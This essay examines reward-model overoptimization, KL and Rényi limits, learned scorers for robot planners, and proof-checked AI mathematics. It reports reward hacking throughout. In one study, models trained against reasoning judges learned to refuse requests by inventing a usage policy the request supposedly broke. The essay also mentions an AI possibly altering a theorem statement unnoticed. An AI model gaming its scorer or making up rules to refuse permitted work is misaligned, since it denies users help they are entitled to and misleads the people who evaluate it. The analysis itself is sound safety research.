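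A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment didn't test the theorem's requirement that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple. But it did show a trained AI adopting a simple behavior that the imitator had failed to rule out. The larger budget was also close to the distance in the billion-to-one example, since a quantilizer with q at one in a billion is about 20.7 nats from its base model.

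Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the correct model is among those it keeps, no action gets more probability than the human would give it, so a limit on distance from the imitator also limits distance from the human. The requests for help reduce the system's autonomy, although they become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator with a practical amount of computation. Even if someone finds a way, Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow only "decently-superhuman performance", because a rule against radically inhuman behavior may also exclude some of the best plans.

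## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against one reward model

In a quantilizer, one number sets both search power and distance from the base distribution. In the usual methods for improving language models, the two can vary separately. These methods score answers with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers can optimize against it in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so the search happens at run time and the model stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model over many steps until high-scoring answers become likely, and the finished model writes only one answer.

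### True quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how each method affects true quality. Collecting so many human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

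Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the model it started from. Counting the gold score R from zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early improvement and β reflects how quickly further optimization destroys it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

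Larger proxies gave smaller values of β, so better proxies withstood more optimization. The size of the language model being optimized made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the proxy more in this setting, but the experiment covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought these models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose.

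*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Models with a loose KL limit performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

### The same KL, spent differently

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the KL. Rank the base model's possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of n lands at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

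KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

The formula is exact if no two answers tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one. It gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as much sampling adds only about 4 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

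Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. KL is still a convenient scale within one method, and researchers continue to use it that way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports best-of-n results from 0 to 5 nats, or up to 405 samples, for three reward models. The answers chosen by the standard model had the highest proxy scores of the three sets and the lowest gold scores.

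A model can have a high KL divergence from the base model without giving better answers. Suppose it begins every answer with a word that the base model uses to open one answer in 1,000, and then continues as the base model would. Each answer it gives is 1,000 times more likely than under the base model, so the KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Picking the best of about 2,700 base-model answers gives the same KL.

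Suppose instead that the only change is in how often the model deletes a customer's files, from once in a trillion answers for the base model to once in 1,000 for the optimized model. The KL is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), less a small correction, or 0.02 nats. By KL, the verbal habit is about 350 times as large a change. But a service that answers a million questions a day would go from one deletion in about 2,700 years to 1,000 deletions a day.

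The order-2 Rényi divergence reverses the ranking. It averages the density ratio before taking the logarithm, so a rare but very large ratio counts heavily.

| Change to the base model | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 answers | 5.9 | 6.2 | 1,000 |
| Rare opening word in every answer | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| One-in-a-trillion act, once in 1,000 answers | 0.02 | 13.8 | 1 billion |

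Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because it can only pick an answer that appears among the n samples. This caps the density ratio at n, as a quantilizer caps it at 1/q. Reinforcement learning has no such cap. At 10 nats, best-of-n with 60,000 samples can raise the probability of an act from one in a trillion to at most 6 in 100 million. Another system at the same 10 nats could commit the act in more than a third of its answers.

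### Heavy-tailed errors

Reinforcement learning moves toward such rare acts only if the scorer rewards them, so the danger depends on the scorer's largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the measured reward into true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Financial returns behave like this, with occasional jumps far beyond the ordinary range. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, with no more true quality than the base model.

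Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. Raising that frequency to 1 in 100 increases the average measured reward by at least 10 points and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all answers stay the same, so true quality hardly changes. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, a gain of 10 points by this method would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

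If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality can rise without limit as developers loosen the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also showed that tails matter in much the same way when a system selects answers like a quantilizer. Under heavy-tailed errors, a quantilizer that selects hard enough would keep its cap on harm but gain almost nothing in quality.

These theorems are about which policies exist, and training may not find the bad ones. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so this was a very inefficient way to exploit the reward model.

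The fall in true quality in the 2022 experiments is still puzzling, because reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality. For example, a scorer might judge excellent and terrible essays perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Very high scores would then go mostly to mediocre essays that were overrated by chance, and selecting harder would return more of them.

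In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, to give them heavy tails. This doesn't change the ranking of answers, so best-of-n would pick the same answers as before, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it typically rose and leveled off.

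Zhang and colleagues then let a model attack a reward model with token sequences that can decode to nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising, while an outside reward model's score rose and then fell. Both scores leveled off under Rényi penalties. The experiment used small models and a reward model in place of people, but the results fit the deletion example, in which a change that barely increases the KL penalty greatly increases a Rényi penalty.

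*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies a related idea at run time. The method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the sampled scores is and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavier. It did better than fixed selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests.

### Pessimistic reward models

If scoring errors cause the harm, developers can try to remove the errors that optimization would exploit, without limiting distance. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and use it to pick the best of 64 answers. They then lower its scores for the kinds of answer it picked, relative to its scores for a reference model's answers, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in the data. Over many rounds, this removes high scores that were due to error, while answers well supported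 by the data still score highly.

They tested this on summaries of online posts, with language models of about one billion parameters. Another model judged how often the summaries beat human ones:

| Reward model | KL penalty in training | KL reached (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

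Training against the ordinary reward model failed badly without a KL penalty, but training against the pessimistic one worked best without it. The system trained against the pessimistic model without the penalty ended up 114 nats from the base model, a distance that best-of-n would need about 10⁵⁰ samples to reach, and it still wrote decent summaries. A system can therefore move far from the base model without reward hacking, which means getting high scores for poor work.

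The greater distance didn't bring much ability either. The pessimistic model at 114 nats beat the ordinary one at 9.2 nats by only 0.6 percentage points. The advantage was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic model scored 98.3% and the ordinary one 91.8%. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method, but only in comparison with policies that the preference data cover well. The guarantee doesn't extend to plans unlike anything people have compared, and transformative plans may be of that kind.

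If "optimization strength" means KL, these cases undermine both main premises of the pessimistic argument. A system can be dangerous at 0.02 nats or harmless at 114, so there is no general level D above which danger begins. A change to the opening word alone can also add 6.9 nats without adding any capability, so a high KL is little evidence that a system is near T.

### Where newer scorers fail

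A judge that scores answers can look accurate and still be unsafe to optimize. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that scores typical answers correctly but overrates a few rare bad ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad and the judge rates it one point above a good one. This error rarely shows up in ordinary samples. But KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Once the penalty is weak enough for one point to multiply the odds by 22,000, about 96% of answers are bad, and the trained model's KL divergence from the original model is 6.4 nats.

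Experts who check typical answers will rarely see the bad ones, so Dandapanthula and colleagues ask experts to label answers that an optimized model might produce. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with labels on typical answers did not.

More human data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

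√(min{ln M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K the KL budget. Beyond about ln M nats, a larger KL budget has little left to exploit except the proxy's errors. In their theory, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so a comparison teaches nothing about answers outside it, and real reward models do generalize. Still, the formula closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

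The gold model can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge. When they trained language models against smaller judges that scored answers immediately, the gold score rose and then fell, as in 2022. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score stayed high, but the language models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request broke, and add a note that the refusal was appropriate.

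This trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred a small Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought language models were too weak to use such tactics and warned that their curves might break down once models became capable enough. The curve did change here, in a way that hid the failure, so a high gold score is good evidence only if the gold judge doesn't share the smaller judges' weaknesses.

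### KL penalties in practice

Developers usually limit KL by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score still depended only on the KL reached. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Liu and colleagues also found that a penalty did not improve performance.

In other recent tests, a strong enough penalty did prevent reward hacking, but it also limited the gain in accuracy. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader up to half the time. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy then stayed within three points of the untrained model's. This is a small-scale example of the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. The tradeoff came from the choice of penalty, because the paper's proposed method suppressed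 the hacking and kept the accuracy gain.

A KL penalty can also preserve bad behavior. In some runs described in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing how often the model gave wrong answers that the grader accepted. A stronger KL penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it kept the model close to the base model's mixture of right and wrong answers.

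*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. The paper's method instead suppresses only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable. In the paper's tests, this method reached a higher peak gold score than any of the KL penalties it was compared with.

### What a KL limit restrains

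A KL limit caps how often a model can do something its base model would almost never do. If the base model gives an act a tiny probability p, a limit of K nats allows the act in slightly more than K/ln(1/p) of answers. For a one-in-a-trillion act, that is about 4% of answers at 1 nat and 39% at 10 nats. The cap is a weak protection because it depends on the logarithm of p. If safety training makes the act a million times rarer in the base model, the cap at 1 nat falls by only about a third, whereas under best-of-n it would fall a millionfold.

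The limit also doesn't control how much damage each act causes, but developers can reduce that damage by restricting the model's access. Suppose a customer-service model can issue refunds of at most $100 and can do no other harm. By Pinsker's inequality, under a limit of K nats the probability of any set of answers can change by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats that is 10 percentage points, so the expected loss can rise by at most $10 per answer, however bad the scorer is. If the same model could move the company's whole bank balance, the expected loss could rise by up to a tenth of the balance per answer under the same limit.

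## A robot planner with an exact scorer and with learned ones

Gao and colleagues used a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality. In a simulated robot task, the simulator computes the true reward, so researchers can give the same search either that reward or an approximation learned from human judgments. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) did this with a robot planner and then increased the amount of search. The task, the robot and its freedom to act stay the same in each comparison, so search power rises while breadth, autonomy and access stay fixed.

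### How the planner searches

The planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behavior, which serves as the base distribution. At every time step it goes through the same routine:

1. It works out the next 20 actions that the cloned policy would take.
2. It makes 256 variations of that sequence by adding random noise.
3. It runs each variation in the simulator, and the scorer adds up the reward over the 20 steps.
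4. It gives each variation a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the temperature.
5. It takes the weighted average of the 256 sequences, executes the first action of that average, and starts over.

A lower temperature λ means harder search. A plan that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times the weight at λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, and about 10⁴³ times the weight at λ = 0.01, which they call hard search. As λ approaches zero, the planner takes the top plan out of 256 at every step, which is 8 bits of selection each time. At a very high temperature, all plans count equally, so there is no search.

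The exact scorer is the simulator's own reward. The learned scorers are small networks trained on pairs of clips, each labeled with which clip is better. For two simulated walkers, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, the labels come from *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which collected them from about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics. These labels agree with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. Most of the arm labels come from a program that ranks the clips by true reward and makes some random mistakes. Bakshi and Bose also labeled several hundred pairs themselves, without knowing the true scores.

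### What harder search did

The table gives the true return, which is the total true reward over an episode. The numbers are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Scorer | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Exact | 412 | 884 | 980 |
| HalfCheetah | Crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | Exact | 502 | 575 | 396 |
| Hopper | Crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 |
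| Drawer | 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 |
| Drawer | 2,000 synthetic labels | 898 | 899 | 948 |
| Drawer | 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate-slide | 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 |
| Plate-slide | 2,000 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 977 | 319 |

With the exact scorer, hard search also beat the cloned policy on the drawer (1,090) and on plate-slide (1,139). With most of the learned scorers, it did much worse than the cloned policy. With the scorer trained on human labels, hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. The arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. With the scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels, the arm often parked in a corner of the workspace that it never reached in the recordings but that the scorer rated highly.

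Another search algorithm was the strongest optimizer Bakshi and Bose tried with the exact scorer, but on the arm it hurt performance the most with learned scorers. On plate-slide, it scored 68 and never succeeded.

The same amount of search on the same drawer gave 1,090 with one scorer and 216 with another. If "optimization strength" means search power, the danger premise of the pessimistic argument can't be right as stated, because there is no single level D of search at which harm begins for every scorer. The harm here came from the scorer's errors, which harder search turned into actions.

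Someone who accepts the pessimistic argument can fairly answer that transformative tasks won't come with an exact scorer. The question is then how good a learned scorer has to be, and that depends partly on the task. On the drawer, search began to help at roughly 1,200 synthetic labels, but on plate-slide 2,000 were too few. On window-open, search helped at every label budget, raising the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. For a simple class of scorers, Bakshi and Bose show that the number of labels sufficient for safe search grows in proportion to how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labeled examples did, so plans unlike anything people have judged would need the most labels.

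### When a gain is certain

Bakshi and Bose prove a theorem about what a planner can know in advance. Take the 256 plans at one moment. The scorer predicts that shifting weight toward the high-scoring plans will bring some gain over an equal weighting. The true gain can differ from this prediction by at most

σ · s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the 256 plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. s is 0 when every plan gets equal weight and about 16 when one plan gets all the weight. Only differences between the errors matter. If the scorer overrates every plan by ten points, the weights are the same as they would be without the error.

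A gain is certain only if the predicted gain is larger than σ · s, and the predicted gain can never exceed s times the standard deviation of the scores. So if the errors vary at least as much as the scores do, no weighting can guarantee an improvement, and the safest choice is not to search. Some amount of search is sure to help exactly when the scores correlate positively with the true returns across the planner's own proposals.

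This is a weak guarantee, since the certain gain may be tiny and may require very gentle search. Hard search requires a far more accurate scorer. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, while the worst-case error on that plan is about 16σ. A certain gain then requires σ to be less than about 0.18 of the scores' standard deviation, which takes a correlation of about 0.98. Sampling more plans weakens the guarantee, because the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of plans, much faster than the top score does.

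Worst cases are rare, and search often helps without any guarantee. But the planner adds noise to the cloned plan, which lowers its true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations in most settings. Averaging many noisy plans cancels much of this noise, whereas hard search picks one noisy plan and has to make up the loss by choosing well. On window-open, the noise lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so search produced a net gain.

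### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

The usual check on a learned scorer is its accuracy on labeled pairs held out from training. The drawer scorer with 500 labels passes with 88% accuracy, but across the planner's own proposals its scores have a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The Hopper scorer's correlation with the true reward is only 0.08 per step on the labeled data, but 0.66 on the proposals.

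The two tests require the scorers to make different comparisons. Many pairs of drawer recordings are easy to tell apart because the recordings range from clean runs to heavily disturbed ones, whereas the planner's 256 proposals are all variations on one plan from one position. As the planner searches harder, the robot also reaches positions that the recordings never covered, where the scorers usually rank the proposals even less well.

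The human labels show that accuracy on held-out data can be a misleading check. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, and the scorer they produced was the most accurate on held-out data (97%) but the worst to plan with. The problem seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the person marked as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they dropped the 55 close pairs instead, the drawer never opened. The planner mostly chooses between plans that look almost alike, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

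Labeling the planner's own behavior helps a great deal. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on clips of that behavior, the return on the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. With a cautious average of five scorers, it reached 975, above the cloned policy's return. Dandapanthula and colleagues found a similar result with language models.

The other remedy is to search less. One rule estimates the correlation from 100 ranked pairs of proposals and uses it to set the amount of search. With this rule, the planner opened the drawer in every run, with a return of 840. With the human-label scorer, the rule allowed no search, and the return was 852. Both results are safe but fall short of the 898 that the cloned policy gets by itself. Limiting the search made the planner safe but useless on this task, in Yudkowsky's phrase, whereas a better scorer made it useful as well.

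### The Hopper exception

On Hopper, hard search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the exact scorer. With the crowd-trained scorer the return ended at 356, which is hardly distinguishable from 396 given standard errors of 26 and 39. Errors in the learned scorer therefore can't explain most of this loss.

The planner looks only 20 steps ahead. Gymnasium's *Hopper* page gives a default step of 0.008 seconds, so 20 steps cover 0.16 seconds. The robot earns a point for every step it stays upright and more for moving forward, and a fall ends the episode. A lunge can raise the score over the next 0.16 seconds and still make a fall unavoidable a moment later. At temperatures of 1 and below, the robot fell in most runs. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page gives a default step of 0.05 seconds, so the same planner looks one second ahead there. HalfCheetah episodes also never end early.

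One could also call this scorer error, since a sum over 20 steps is an inexact measure of a whole episode. But perfect labels would not have kept the robot on its foot, though planning more than 20 steps ahead might have.

Plate-slide is a mixed case. The plans the planner selected really were better over 20 steps, and the loss arose because those gains did not carry over to the whole episode. Yet the planner did well with the exact scorer when it also looked 20 steps ahead. Bakshi and Bose suggest, but have not proved, that the learned scorer favored plans that looked good when the planner chose them but not when it planned again a step later. The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it covers only the choice among plans at each moment.

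### Distance, safety and larger scorers

Harder search also moves the planner further from the cloned policy, so this experiment can't separate the effects of search power and distance. Within each task, the true return roughly followed the curve ad − bd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Gao and colleagues had fitted the same formula to best-of-n.

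An experiment with reinforcement learning comes closer to holding distance fixed. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Policies trained on a learned reward model ended 2.46 nats per decision from where they started, and those trained on the true outcome ended at 2.33. Training on the learned reward raised the wrong-drawer rate by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for training on the true outcome. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on the learned reward and 10.0% after training on the true outcome. Success rose in both groups, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

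Bakshi and Bose let their planner test its plans in the true simulator, whereas a real robot has to predict what its actions will do. When they replaced the simulator with a learned model on the HalfCheetah and drawer tasks, hard search still helped with the exact scorer and hurt with learned ones. Prediction errors can also do harm. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a learned model predicted that a cube would stick to the robot's arm after a missed grasp. Better search can't correct such a prediction, but retraining the model on the planner's failures raised success in one setting from 66.6% to 84.8%.

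All of Bakshi and Bose's robots are simulated, the scorers are small networks, and most results are averages of only ten runs. The human labels come from two people on two tasks. The only harm measured is poor performance, such as a drawer staying shut or a robot falling over. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues counted safety violations in simulation, such as touching an obstacle or a human hand. With an exact scorer, choosing among 75 candidate actions instead of one cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With deliberately faulty scorers, the share fell only to 9.1%. On average, the faults removed most of the benefit of search but did not make the robot more dangerous. In one group of tasks, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, but Khattar and colleagues picked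 that group after seeing the results.

A large learned scorer can also be good enough to improve a robot's choice of actions. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on 20 million synthetic comparisons and used it to choose among a small batch of sampled actions. On a physical robot, success on unfamiliar tasks rose by 25 percentage points. In simulation, selecting actions with a different learned scorer made the same base policy perform worse than it did without selection.

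## AI search in mathematics, where answers can be checked

Board games have an exact scorer, because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a network trained to imitate human players to suggest moves, then searched ahead from those suggestions. In the second game, it played a move that the network had given a probability of about one in 10,000. If AlphaGo was certain to play that move, the density ratio was about 10,000 and the KL divergence on that turn was about 9.2 nats.

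A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing millions of games against itself. It saw no human games, so nothing kept its play close to human habit. In chess it examined tens of thousands of positions a second, far more than a person could but only about a thousandth as many as its opponent, Stockfish. AlphaZero still won their match, because training had given it better judgment about which positions to examine.

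Neither program endangered anyone, so great search power and great distance from human play are not sufficient for danger. But we can't tell from these two cases whether the programs were harmless because their scorer was exact, because they had no competence outside board games, or because they had no access to anything but the board. AI results in mathematics from 2026 are more informative because they came mostly from systems that can do much else.

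### How much search the results took

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can.

OpenAI's staff launched groups of AI agents on September 1 and gave them different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a simpler problem, the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and shared the best ideas from each group with the others. The winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents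 started. On the way to the proof, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute.

The agents had a good deal of autonomy, since nobody could have approved every step, but people chose the problem and steered the groups. Quanta Magazine described the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

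Other results took far less search. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the cost of all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

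| Result | Search at run time |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 agents at once, 130 billion tokens |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
| October manuscripts | Mostly one agent with one prompt, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Ten earlier results | About $200 of tokens per result |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* linked the October results to the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Much the same model therefore succeeded once with thousands of agents and many times with a single agent. The problems differed in difficulty, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the extra search contributed. But a model that has learned enough can evidently solve open problems with modest search at run time.

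### A counterexample that brute force would miss

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. Some of these maps never fold or flatten a small region, so they are reversible near every point. The conjecture was that any such map is also reversible as a whole, meaning that no two points land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's language model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

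The mathematician Terence Tao writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the coordinates renamed x, y and z, its three components are:

- (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
- y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near a point, is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, and Tao called the verification extremely quick. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed it with a proof checker.

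Finding the map is much harder. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, and the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and this one uses larger coefficients.

Mathematicians have since explained the map geometrically. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can arise in three ways, depending on which factor is kept separate from the other two, which is why three points can map to the same point. One step of the construction still looks like a miracle to Tao.

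The counterexample is extremely rare among possible maps, so it scores high on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits. But Fable may have tested far fewer maps than that score suggests, because the people who prompted it and its own knowledge of mathematics could have narrowed the search enormously beforehand.

### How a proof checker works

Few results are so easy to check by hand. For long proofs, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which they write both the theorem and its proof. Every step must follow, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, however persuasively it is written.

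Suppose an AI attempts 10,000 proofs and only one is correct. If a learned grader accepts that proof but also accepts one in every thousand flawed ones, about ten flawed proofs will pass too. More attempts would produce more of both, and if the AI also trains against the grader, it may learn to write flawed proofs that pass more often. The proof checker Lean would accept only correct proofs, however many the AI attempted.

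But Lean gives only a pass or a fail. The exact scorer in the robot experiments ranked 256 plans at every step, whereas Lean can't rank unfinished arguments by how close they are to a proof. OpenAI used Lean after the agents had found their argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate and verify it. During the search, the agents presumably relied on their own judgment of which ideas were promising. Mistakes in that judgment could waste time, but the final check kept them out of the theorem.

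Results without formal proofs lack this protection. According to Chen, OpenAI warned that such results in its October release might contain errors. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The kernel would have rejected a formal proof that contained such an error.

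### What the checker cannot check

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but that statement may not be what the mathematician meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number, the theorem becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but the real conjecture would still be open.

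Goodhart's law still applies to the theorem statement. A sound kernel rejects false steps no matter how hard the system searches, but a harder search can find a loophole in a badly written statement. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that formal proofs are highly sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that experts often have to check the formulation themselves.

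Checking the statement is still far less work than checking the proof. For OpenAI's ten earlier results, a reader inspects twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The reader must also check that the proof has no added axioms and no unfinished steps, which Lean lets authors mark with a placeholder. In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and using other programs to compare the finished proofs with them. This prevents an AI that writes the proof from changing the statement unnoticed.

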